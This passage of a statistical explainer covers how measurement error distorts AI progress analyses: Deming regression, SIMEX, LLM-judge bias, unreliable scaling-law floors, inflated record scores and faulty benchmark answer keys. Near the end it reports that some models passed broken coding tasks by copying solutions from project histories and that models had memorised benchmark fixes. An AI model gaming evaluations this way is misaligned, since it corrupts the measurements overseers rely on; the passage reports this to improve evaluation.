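Deming regression also allows for error in both scores. An ordinary regression line minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line, as if the horizontal values were exact. A Deming line minimises slanted distances, at an angle that depends on how much scatter belongs to each axis. If Vs and Vf are the variances of the start and final ratings, C is their covariance and δ is the ratio of the scatter in the final ratings to the error variance of the starts, the slope of final on start is

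[Vf − δVs + √((Vf − δVs)² + 4δC²)] / 2C.

Subtracting 1 gives the slope for gains. In the example, Vs = 2,000, Vf = 1,700 and C = 1,200. The correct value of δ is 2, which gives −0.25, because differences in true gains scatter the points vertically as much as measurement error does. Setting δ = 1 on the grounds that all the ratings have equally large errors would ignore this extra scatter and give −0.12. Repeating the ratings would not reveal the extra scatter, because it isn't measurement error.

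The final ratings may also be noisier than the starting ratings, for instance if the new models have few votes. The last column below shows the answers when every error in the final ratings doubles.

| Method | Original data | Final errors doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Second start as predictor | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Blomqvist with λ = 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Instrumental variable | −0.25 | −0.25 |
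| Oldham | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Deming with δ = 1 | −0.12 | +0.44 |

Oldham's and Deming's methods now make strong models appear to gain more. For leaderboards, where new models routinely have fewer votes than old ones, this seems to me a more serious objection than the one about the midpoint.

### Adding noise to remove it

Many analyses are too complicated for a simple formula like Blomqvist's. Cook and Stefanski (1994) described an alternative, SIMEX, in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*. Researchers add random noise to their data in increasing amounts, repeat the analysis each time, and plot how the answer changes. They then extend the curve backwards past the original data to estimate the answer without measurement error.

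In the example, the error variance of a starting rating is 400. Increasing that variance by 400 changes the average fitted slope from −0.40 to −0.50, and increasing it by 800 changes the slope to −0.57. The error-free slope corresponds to an added variance of −400, so it has to be extrapolated. A straight line through the first two results gives −0.30 at that point, and a quadratic curve through all three gives −0.27, compared with the true slope of −0.25.

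Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, explain that the quadratic under-corrects because the real curve usually gets steeper as the noise decreases, while a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. They don't think this is always a drawback, because a slight under-correction can make the estimate less variable. In their experience, a few simple curves work well in most problems, and they suggest adding up to about twice the original error variance. They warn that the perfect result in their own demonstration depended on knowing the error variance, finding the exact curve and having normally distributed data. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) offers a version of the method that doesn't require normal errors.

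When the outcome is a gain, researchers have to add the extra noise to the starting rating before calculating the gain, because the original error affected both the rating and the gain. Adding noise only to the horizontal axis corrects for attenuation alone. With the right curve, that mistake turns −0.40 into −0.50, which is further from the truth.

*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) shows how SIMEX can change results that depend on an LLM judge, a language model that grades text. The paper examines which features of an interviewee's answer predict how much the answer contributes to a study's findings. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers from 343 interviews on seven features and on their contribution to the findings. Clarity, which developers of interviewing systems often use as a measure of quality, had almost no predictive value. But noise in the judge's ratings could have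 made a real effect look weaker.

To check this, Ivey and colleagues added normally distributed noise in proportion to each rating's unreliability, then extrapolated back to zero measurement error. They measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each coefficient is how much the contribution rating rises with one extra point on a feature, holding the others fixed.

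| Feature | Original coefficient | After SIMEX | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.922 | 1.320 | Before and after |
| Personal meaning | 0.210 | 0.210 | Before and after |
| Specificity | 0.097 | 0.080 | Before and after |
| Relevance to the question just asked | 0.081 | 0.040 | Before only |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 | Before only |
| Understandable out of context | 0.030 | −0.013 | Before only |
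| Clarity | 0.002 | 0.011 | Neither |

The correction increased the largest coefficient by 43%. Dividing the original coefficient by 0.69, the agreement between the judge and human raters on that feature, gives a similar value of 1.34. Clarity still had no detectable effect, so attenuation by random noise probably doesn't explain the null result.

The three features that lost significance show that correction doesn't always make effects larger. When a strong predictor is noisy, the coefficients of weaker predictors correlated with it can include part of its effect. This probably happened with spontaneity, whose coefficient fell almost to zero once the correction restored the full effect of relevance.

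The SIMEX correction assumes that errors in the feature and outcome ratings are independent, which is doubtful because the same judge produced both. Ivey and colleagues examined 40 cases where the judge and the humans disagreed most. In 10 of them, the judge rated short, confirmatory replies lower than people did on most measures. If the judge marks down a short reply for both relevance and contribution, its errors create a correlation between the two ratings. SIMEX does not remove that correlation and may magnify it.

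### Estimating the true ratings

Hierarchical models are more general and treat the true ratings as unknowns to estimate. Researchers assume that the true starts and gains come from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and that the measurements scatter around the true values. They then jointly estimate how much the true starts vary, how much the true gains vary, and how the starts and gains are related.

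Zerbe, Wu and Zucker, in *Studying the relationship between change and initial value in longitudinal studies*, restated Blomqvist's problem in this form. Chiolero and colleagues likewise describe his correction as an application of such a model. A hierarchical model therefore has no special advantage with only two occasions and one known error variance. It becomes useful when AI models have been measured many times, or when some ratings are more precise than others. In the simulated cohorts, a hierarchical model using all six yearly measurements recovered the true relationship. With two occasions, researchers still need an extra measurement or a separate estimate of the error.

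These models pull each noisy rating towards the average. With λ = 0.8, model A's first rating of 1,084 becomes 1,067. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, found eight studies that proposed formulas to correct for regression to the mean. Several of the formulas shrink a measurement in a similar way, but most of them predict the next score, and only one estimates the true starting value.

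Plotting the original gains against the shrunken ratings gives a slope of −0.50, because shrinking reduces the spread of the ratings but leaves the errors in the gains. Recalculating each gain from the shrunken starting rating gives the correct slope of −0.25. This two-step method is called regression calibration, and the statistics package Stata has routines for both regression calibration and SIMEX.

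### Errors that survive correction

All these methods need some way to separate error from truth, and shared errors can make that impossible. Suppose an LLM judge picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time. In the usual model of pairwise votes, that result could come from a one-point advantage in quality, a one-point bias towards long answers, or half a point of each.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons between fixed answers cannot show whether a judge prefers longer answers because it is biased or because they are better. If x is an answer's length, θ its quality and c the judge's bias, replacing θ with θ + δx and c with c − δ leaves every predicted vote unchanged, for any number δ. In the 48 sets of real judgments they checked, every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Adding a hierarchical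 model doesn't solve this, because it produces a single "debiased" score only by assuming that quality and length are unrelated.

When that assumption was roughly true, the correction made five biased judges much better at identifying the best answers. But when better answers also tended to be longer, the correction removed real quality along with the bias. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the correction against a few trusted labels, or measuring the bias directly by showing the judge short and long versions of the same content.

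Blomqvist's formula doesn't correct errors that grow with the true score, even when they don't depend on style. If a test recorded every point of improvement up to 1,000 but only half of each point above it, a model that went from 950 to 980 would gain 30 points on the test, while one that went from 1,000 to 1,030 would gain 15. Repeated tests would agree perfectly, so λ would be 1 and the formula would leave both gains unchanged.

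The random errors may also be larger for stronger models. Suppose gains are truly constant, but λ is 0.9 in a weak group of models and 0.5 in a strong group. Fitted separately, the groups have slopes of −0.1 and −0.5. Correcting both with the average λ of 0.7 gives slopes of +0.29 and −0.29, so the fit still shows a bend, and each group needs its own λ to remove it.

A correction can also give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If models gain 30 points until they reach some limit and nothing after that, no single slope describes them. Noise makes the limit harder to see because it mixes up models from either side of it. Chiolero and colleagues say that no satisfactory method exists when growth isn't close to a straight line and is measured only twice.

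A correct slope also does not establish why gains differ. Chiolero and colleagues describe a "horse-racing effect", in which the fastest horses are already ahead at the first measurement and continue to pull away. Similarly, a developer that has been improving quickly may start with a high rating and gain more, even if the high rating does not contribute to the gain. This could hide diminishing returns to a better starting model.

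### Simulating a case with no flattening

Simulated data with a known answer, which ecologists used to test their population model, can also show whether a correction works. To check a claim of flattening, researchers can:

1. Create true starting scores with the estimated true spread, not the wider spread of the measured scores.
2. Give every model the same expected gain, plus a realistic amount of scatter.
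3. Add the known measurement errors to the starting and final scores.
4. Run exactly the same analysis as on the real data.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and see how often noise alone produces a slope as steep as the real one.

If the errors for the eight models follow bell curves, the simulated slopes would centre on −0.20, but about a quarter would be −0.40 or steeper. The original slope is therefore poor evidence of diminishing returns, even though returns do diminish in this example. With the same amount of noise, it would take about 60 models for a slope of −0.40 to be two standard errors from the −0.20 expected from noise alone.

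Step 4 has to reproduce any decisions about which data to keep. If a dataset contains only models whose starting rating exceeded some threshold, that selection will artificially narrow the spread of starting ratings more than the spread of final ratings. Under Oldham's method, this would look like stronger models gaining more. The simulation will reveal the problem only if it applies the same threshold.

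Running the simulation with real flattening built in also shows how often a test would detect it. If the true slope is −0.25, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the flattening in a sample of eight models only about one time in eight. Finding no significant flattening in so few models is therefore very weak evidence that gains are constant.

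## Errors in the scale variable and the estimated floor of a scaling law

In a plot of gains against starting scores, the noise on the horizontal axis comes from a test. In a scaling curve, the horizontal axis is usually compute. A laboratory can count the operations in its own training runs, but outsiders have to estimate them from clues such as the number of chips or the length of the run, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

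### Compute estimated from outside

Scaling laws use the logarithm of compute, so an error by a constant factor becomes an error of constant size. Let x be a model's true log compute and w = x + e an outsider's estimate, with classical error e. Unlike an error in a starting score, e doesn't enter the outcome, so it causes attenuation without regression to the mean. Suppose performance is a + bx + cx², where a negative c means diminishing returns on these axes. If x and e both follow bell curves and we measure them from their averages, models with the estimate w have an average true value of λw. The average of x² is λ²w² plus a constant, so

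average performance = constant + λb·w + λ²c·w².

Noise in measured compute multiplies the slope by λ and the curvature by λ². If the standard deviation is a factor of ten for true compute and a factor of three for the errors, λ is about 0.81, so the slope shrinks by a fifth and the curvature by a third. With the same errors, a group of models whose true compute has a standard deviation of only a factor of three has a λ of 0.5, so the slope shrinks by half and the curvature by three quarters.

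This error understates both returns and how quickly they diminish. In an invented example, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 points for an average model, and that rate falls by 4 points with every tenfold step above the average. At λ = 0.8, the plot shows a rate of 8 points that falls by 2.56 points per step. Outsiders would underestimate the rate for the average model (8 points instead of 10) and overestimate it for a model with a hundred times more compute (2.9 points instead of 2).

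Under the same assumptions, a power law with a floor keeps exactly the same floor, but its exponent α becomes λα. Noise of this kind therefore makes progress appear to need more compute than it does, but doesn't create a false limit. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.8, halving the loss above the floor appears to take about 5,800 times as much compute instead of 1,024.

An outsider who knows λ can correct the slope by dividing it by λ, and the curvature by dividing it by λ², but only if the error is classical. It may not be, because a careful estimator may already have pulled extreme guesses towards more typical values. If each estimate equals the average true compute of models with the same evidence, the true values scatter around the estimates. The slope then needs no correction, and dividing it by λ would overcorrect. The curvature needs no correction either if the scatter is equally large at every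 estimated value.

Errors in compute make a straight trend look curved when their size changes along the compute axis. Suppose performance really rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute throughout, but developers published the compute only for their older models, so it has to be estimated for the newest ones. If λ is 0.95 for the older group and 0.5 for the newer one, the fitted slopes are 9.5 and 5, and returns appear to have almost halved.

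A systematic error can have the same effect without any scatter. If outsiders overestimate the compute of the newest models by a factor of two, those models land 3 points below the line and appear to show a shortfall. Underestimates would raise them relative to the line, which could hide a real shortfall. Estimating compute from a model's test scores is worse still, because an underperforming model would get a low compute estimate and land back on the line.

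Laboratories also have this problem to some extent, because they have to decide which parameters to count. The usual formula for training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads). But the embedding, a table that turns tokens into numbers, adds parameters while requiring almost no arithmetic, and it makes up a larger share of small models. Counting it therefore overstates the compute of small models most. This moves their points to the right, which makes the early part of the curve too steep and the later part seem to flatten. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of counting parameters in models with as few as 4 million of them. Each gave a reasonable scaling law, so this error was probably minor in those experiments.

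### Inferring a floor from a bend

Even when compute is known exactly, the floor is hard to estimate because researchers infer it from a slight bend in the curve on logarithmic axes rather than observing it. The two formulas below start at the same loss, but only the second has a floor, at 1.

| Compute (C) | 3C^(−0.05) | 1 + 2C^(−0.0834) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
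| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 1 billion | 1.06 | 1.36 |

Up to C = 1,000, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.025. A researcher with runs in that range and errors of a few hundredths could hardly choose between them, but their predictions differ greatly at higher compute. The loss falls to 1.36 at a compute of 1 billion under the formula with a floor, and at about 8 million under the other.

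Three runs are enough to show where the sensitivity comes from. If each run uses the same multiple of the previous run's compute, the losses above the floor shrink by the same ratio each time. Calling the losses L₁, L₂ and L₃, this means that (L₂ − floor)² = (L₁ − floor)(L₃ − floor), which gives

floor = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂).

The denominator is a small difference between much larger numbers, so a small error in one run changes the estimated floor a lot. With the first formula in the table, the true floor is zero, and runs at C = 1, 32 and 1,000 have losses of 3.00, 2.52 and 2.12. The denominator is then only 0.075.

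| Error | Estimated floor |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Middle run 0.01 too low | 0.53 |
| Middle run 0.01 too high | −0.91 |
| Smallest run 0.05 too high | 0.85 |
| Largest run 0.05 too high | 1.20 |

A loss can't be negative, so fitting programs usually restrict the floor to zero or above. This is sensible, but it makes the errors lopsided. If the middle run is equally likely to be 0.01 too low or 0.01 too high, a restricted fit returns 0.53 half the time and zero the other half, averaging 0.26. When the true floor is at or near zero, noise can raise the estimate but can't push it below zero. Many laboratories could therefore fit such data honestly and still report, on average, a floor that doesn't exist.

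The last two rows of the table are about tuning. Before training a model, developers choose hyperparameters, such as how large a step to take when adjusting the model's parameters. A poor choice can only raise the loss above the best achievable value, so these errors don't average out. If developers tune their small runs thoroughly but can make only one attempt at the largest, a slightly bad choice for that attempt makes the loss look as if it is approaching a floor.

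### What repeated small experiments show

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning matters by training language models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many random hyperparameter settings, then testing the resulting scaling law on larger models. With four settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. Sixteen were too few for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate one only with 256.

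Small models were harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random tuning choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 16 random choices at each size therefore gives about a 73% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and over 99% for the larger. This makes badly tuned large runs a less likely explanation of flattening, although the largest model in these experiments had only 268 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models.

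Undertuned small models can also make a scaling curve appear to have a floor, as the table of three runs shows, if their excess loss shrinks quickly at first and then levels off. If the excess instead shrinks by a constant proportion of the loss with each step in compute, the whole line becomes steeper on logarithmic axes but doesn't bend. The extrapolated law then predicts lower losses than later runs reach, so a well-tuned large run appears to underperform.

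More tuning reduces the error, at a rate that depends on the number of hyperparameters that matter. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the remaining error falls roughly as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random hyperparameter settings tried and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions that affect the loss. They found that γ dropped to one as models grew. Doubling the number of attempts cuts the error to a quarter at γ = 1, but the same reduction takes 16 times as many attempts at γ = 4. Many attempts are feasible on small models because each run takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

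Even careful tuning did not make the estimated floor reliable. Lourie and colleagues independently estimated the scaling law several times, each time using 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimated floors varied "wildly", so the curves separated when extended to larger models. Because the runs differed only by chance, sampling error alone produced these completely different forecasts. Lourie and colleagues conclude that such floors are unreliable until the curve has begun to level off within the data.

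The estimated floor can change which of two designs a scaling law predicts will do better at larger sizes. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalisation layers that keep the numbers inside them in a manageable range, and developers can put these layers before or after the main computing steps. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate floor for each design, their fit predicted that the "after" design would overtake the "before" design at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they fitted one shared floor, the "before" design stayed ahead. Both fits predicted a larger held-out model's results about equally well, so this test gave little reason to prefer either forecast. The researchers favoured the "before" design because it did better at sizes close to those tested and was easier to tune.

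### The Chinchilla floor

The best-known floor comes from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. They estimated E at 1.69.

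Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a published plot and repeated the fit. They obtained a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of about 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.76 to 1.88 and excludes the original value. The 2022 formula also fitted the reconstructed data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported confidence intervals for how model size and data should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

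The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97. Under the original fit, 0.25 of that loss lies above the floor and could be removed by further scaling, compared with only 0.16 under the replication. The correction raised the floor, so in this case the error had made the flattening look smaller than it was. But the new interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the formula is right.

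### Flattening without a floor

That assumption can fail even if every loss is exact. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake, one that scaling removes quickly and one that it removes slowly:

L(C) = C^(−0.3) + 2C^(−0.02)

Both terms eventually vanish, so there is no floor. Runs at C = 1, 32 and 1,000 have losses of 3.00, 2.22 and 1.87, and the three-run formula gives a floor of 1.57. At C = 1 million the true loss is 1.53, which is below the estimated floor.

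The curve flattens because the mistakes that are quick to fix disappear first, leaving those that are slow to fix. On logarithmic axes, its slope goes from −0.11 at C = 1 to −0.04 at C = 1,000 and −0.02 at C = 1 million. Better measurement would not remove this flattening, so it isn't a measurement artefact. The estimated floor of 1.57, however, comes from fitting the wrong formula.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a general result about such mixtures. Let F(N) be a sum of terms a·N^k with positive coefficients a and various exponents k. The local exponent, which is the slope of F on logarithmic axes, is the average of the k values weighted by each term's share of F. It changes at the rate

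d(local exponent) / d(log N) = weighted variance of the exponents.

A variance can't be negative, so the local exponent can only rise or stay the same. If every term is shrinking, the local exponent rises towards zero or the least negative exponent and the curve flattens, but if the terms are growing, the curve gets steeper.

Canale also proves that, unless all the exponents are equal, a single power law fitted by least squares on logarithmic axes underestimates F at every size beyond the fitted range. If F is a loss, larger runs will do worse than forecast, which would look like a shortfall even though each component had followed its own law exactly. If F is a quantity that grows with size, the forecast will underestimate its later growth.

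Canale considers a quantity that grows with model size, the alignment burden, which he defines as the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. He treats the total as a sum over different risks. In his toy model, which uses illustrative numbers, a fit to small sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which suggests that the burden grows more slowly than the model. But the fastest-growing risk that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15 and eventually dominates. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the training compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with an overall exponent of 0.48, while the local slopes approached 1 at the largest sizes. A sum of risks with different exponents would produce this pattern, but the pilot covered too few sizes to establish that as the cause. The theorem also doesn't cover components that saturate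 or disappear as models grow.

### Floors under resampling

How well a formula predicts larger runs is a better test of flattening than the size of its fitted floor. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, using CLIP and MaMMUT, two designs for models that connect images with text. They measured how often the models misidentified pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and fitted formulas with and without a floor to the smaller runs.

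The formula without a floor overestimated the accuracy of all six larger runs. For MaMMUT, the overestimate grew from 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points as compute increased. The formula with a floor predicted 79.7% accuracy for the largest MaMMUT run, which scored 79.4%. Noise in the fitted runs would not usually produce consistent overestimates that grow with compute, so the bend in these error rates is probably real.

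The location of the floor is much less certain. Nezhurina and colleagues estimated MaMMUT's floor at 7.6% error with a learning rate that gradually decreased during training, and at 19.8% with a constant one. Their released MaMMUT model later achieved 19.7%, so the second figure can't be a limit on the design. The estimates are probably just imprecise. A constant rate is usually a worse way to train, but it didn't consistently raise the estimated floor. CLIP's floor hardly moved (11.1% to 12.1%), and on a test of finding the image that matches a caption, it fell from 21.6% to 8.9%.

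Resampling shows how imprecise a floor can be. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that answer questions about images, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but L was the share of questions answered wrongly, and the number of visual tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image) replaced training data. They fitted the formula separately to 20 combinations of model series and benchmark, then repeated each fit 500 times on random samples of the test images, in which some images appeared more than once and others were left out. The table shows five of the 20 floors. In the last column, the exponent is capped at 3 instead of 10.

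| Model series and benchmark | Floor | 95% interval | Floor with smaller exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, MME-RealWorld | 0.46 | 0.440 to 0.480 | 0.38 |
| InternVL3.5, TreeBench | 0.50 | 0.001 to 0.560 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL, TreeBench | 0.40 | 0.001 to 0.520 | 0.40 |
| InternVL3, MME-RealWorld | 0.36 | 0.001 to 0.440 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, HR-Bench | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.001 | 0.001 |

The program could not choose a floor below 0.001, and 12 of the 20 estimates equal that limit. The interval extends down to the limit in 19 of the 20 combinations. The data for InternVL3.5 on TreeBench are compatible with almost no floor, although the estimate of 0.50 alone would suggest that scaling cannot help with half the questions.

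Four of the intervals contain only 0.001 because every refit hit the limit, so their narrowness is not evidence of a precise estimate. A floor near zero also doesn't imply that scaling will soon solve the remaining questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on MME-RealWorld, the estimated floor is 0.001, but the exponent for visual tokens is 0.075, so halving the error by adding visual tokens would take about 10,000 times as many.

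Individual questions give more direct evidence of persistent failure. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the sizes of each model series. In 30.7% of these sequences, average accuracy was below 20%. Of those they could examine in detail, 85% still had accuracy below 20% in the quarter of settings with the most compute. But low accuracy doesn't prove that scaling has no effect, because the probability of the correct answer rose noticeably in 32% of these sequences and fell noticeably in 28%. Only 9.5% of the sequences qualified under a stricter rule that also required this probability to stay nearly constant. Some of these might reflect wrong answer keys, and none shows how a much larger model would perform.

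Only InternVL3.5's floor on MME-RealWorld clearly survived resampling. But lowering the maximum permitted exponent from 10 to 3 moved that floor from 0.46 to 0.38, well outside the original estimate's interval. The fits were worse overall with a maximum of 3, which is a reason to prefer 0.46. However, the exponent for visual tokens had reached 10 in all 500 refits, so the maximum was influencing the floor in both cases.

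Part of the problem was the scale variable, the average number of visual tokens. InternVL models cut images into large tiles, so enlarging an image often adds no tokens, and the average typically varied by a factor of only 1.22. The average also hid differences between questions. When Zhao and colleagues used the exact token count for each question, the typical prediction error fell from 4.1 to 3.1 percentage points. This correction also reduced the number of visual-token exponents stuck at the upper limit from nine of 20 to none.

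## Noisy scores, wrong answer keys and exhausted benchmarks

Unlike random error in compute, random error in a benchmark score leaves the average shape of a scaling curve unchanged. Score errors do bend the curve if people plot only the highest scores, or if the error depends on how good the model is.

### Record scores

Charts of AI progress often show only the best score so far. If n systems are equally good and each score contains independent error of the same size, the highest score exceeds the true value by an amount that grows with n.

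| Systems tested (n) | Expected excess, in standard deviations of the error | Expected record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.0% |

The last column assumes a test of 500 questions and a true score of 80% for every system, so the error has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The first nine extra systems raise the record by 2.8 points, and the next forty raise it by only 1.3. A reader would see progress with diminishing returns, although all the systems are equally good.

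Real leaderboards probably inflate the record by less than this, because all the systems answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score, so only the luck that differs between systems affects which one comes first and by how much.

Testing the record holder on 500 new questions removes the excess, because its luck on the old ones doesn't carry over and its expected score is the true 80%. Evaluators have to accept the first fresh result, since keeping the best of several would inflate the score again. To redraw the whole curve, they would also have to retest the earlier record holders. If the score drops on the new questions, luck may not be the only cause, because the system may have seen some of the old answers in training.

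Lucky records can hide progress too. If the best true score is 80% but a lucky result sets the record at 84%, a new system with a true score of 83% has only about a one-in-four chance of beating it. The chart would most likely stay flat despite the three-point improvement.

### Wrong answer keys

A faulty answer key causes systematic error. Let e be the share of questions that a model truly gets wrong, and ε the share on which the key marks a correct answer wrong. If the faulty questions are as hard as the others and wrong answers never pass, then

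measured error = e + ε(1 − e) = e + ε − eε.

The table shows a model series that halves its true error three times on a test with ε = 0.06.

| True error | Measured error | Reduction in measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 21.0% | |
| 8% | 13.5% | 36% |
| 4% | 9.8% | 28% |
| 2% | 7.9% | 19% |

If the true error rate follows a power law that goes to zero, the measured error rate follows one with a floor of exactly 6%. On a logarithmic plot of the measured rate, steady halving of the true error then looks like a stall, and a researcher could mistake the faults in the answer key for a limit of the models.

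The same data look different when plotted as accuracy, because measured accuracy is 0.94 times true accuracy at every point. A straight line therefore stays straight and becomes 6% less steep. A constant share of wrong answer keys can't explain why accuracy gains are shrinking on linear axes, except that it caps scores at 94%.

Solving for the true error gives e = (measured error − ε) / (1 − ε). This correction works well only while models still make many mistakes. If the measured error is 7.9%, the true error is about 3% when ε is 5%, but about 1% when ε is 7%. Auditors would need to know the answer key's error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell how fast the best models are improving.

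### Faulty coding tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The benchmark has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source software. A model writes each fix without seeing the tests, and the model passes a task only if the fixed program passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

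The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task's description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

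The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may include more faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks were invalid. The table shows the results of applying the answer-key formula to the slowdown, assuming that models always fail faulty tasks.

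| Share of faulty tasks | True error at 74.9% | True error at 80.9% | Reduction in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.1% | 19.1% | 24% |
| 5% | 21.2% | 14.8% | 30% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 40% |
| 16.4% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 69% |

The correction is modest under Epoch AI's estimate, but OpenAI's estimate implies that the best models had eliminated more than two thirds of their remaining errors and had almost no room left to improve.

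But models don't always fail faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter in training, from the software's release notes. A model with a score of 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks if it failed all 82 faulty ones, but only 89% if it passed 31 of them.

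OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some tasks, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Memorisation raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, and it could make models seem to improve when they had not. OpenAI did not publish scores for the sound tasks alone, so the net effect of memorisation and faulty tests on the six-month slowdown is unknown.

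Auditing only the failures also biases the correction. It can find tests that reject good fixes but not tests that accept bad ones, because wrongly accepted fixes are counted as passes. Epoch AI points out that code can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, so the published scores may be too high.

Even the number of tasks has varied. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and that Anthropic tested an earlier model on 489 but later ones on all 500. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks would be 71.5% on 500 if the model failed all 23 omitted ones. This is an extreme case, and Epoch AI expects its own omission of 16 tasks to make a negligible difference. But the 3.4-point drop is more than half of the six-point gain in question.

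### Scores above the supposed ceiling

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks, as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

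Models can pass some broken tasks, so the share of sound tasks, about 70%, is not a ceiling on scores. The best models had already reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even if they had solved every sound task, they must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers did. The number of broken tasks therefore doesn't show that 80.3% is close to the best possible score.

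Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 of the 105 passes on tasks with other faults. Models may have passed these by using the surrounding code to guess what the hidden tests required, or by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

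A better formula includes the share of broken tasks that a model passes, g:

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × accuracy on sound tasks + ε × g.

With ε = 0.3, the overall score of a model series that stays at 90% on sound tasks would rise from 66% to 78% if g rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Broken tasks can therefore hide a real plateau as well as create a false one. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so there was no plateau to explain. It is unclear how much of that rise came from broken tasks, because OpenAI did not separate the scores on sound and broken tasks.

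### Corrected questions and better models

When a benchmark's owners correct its questions, scores can jump without any change in the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42% after human review. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. It corrected 12 and removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level.

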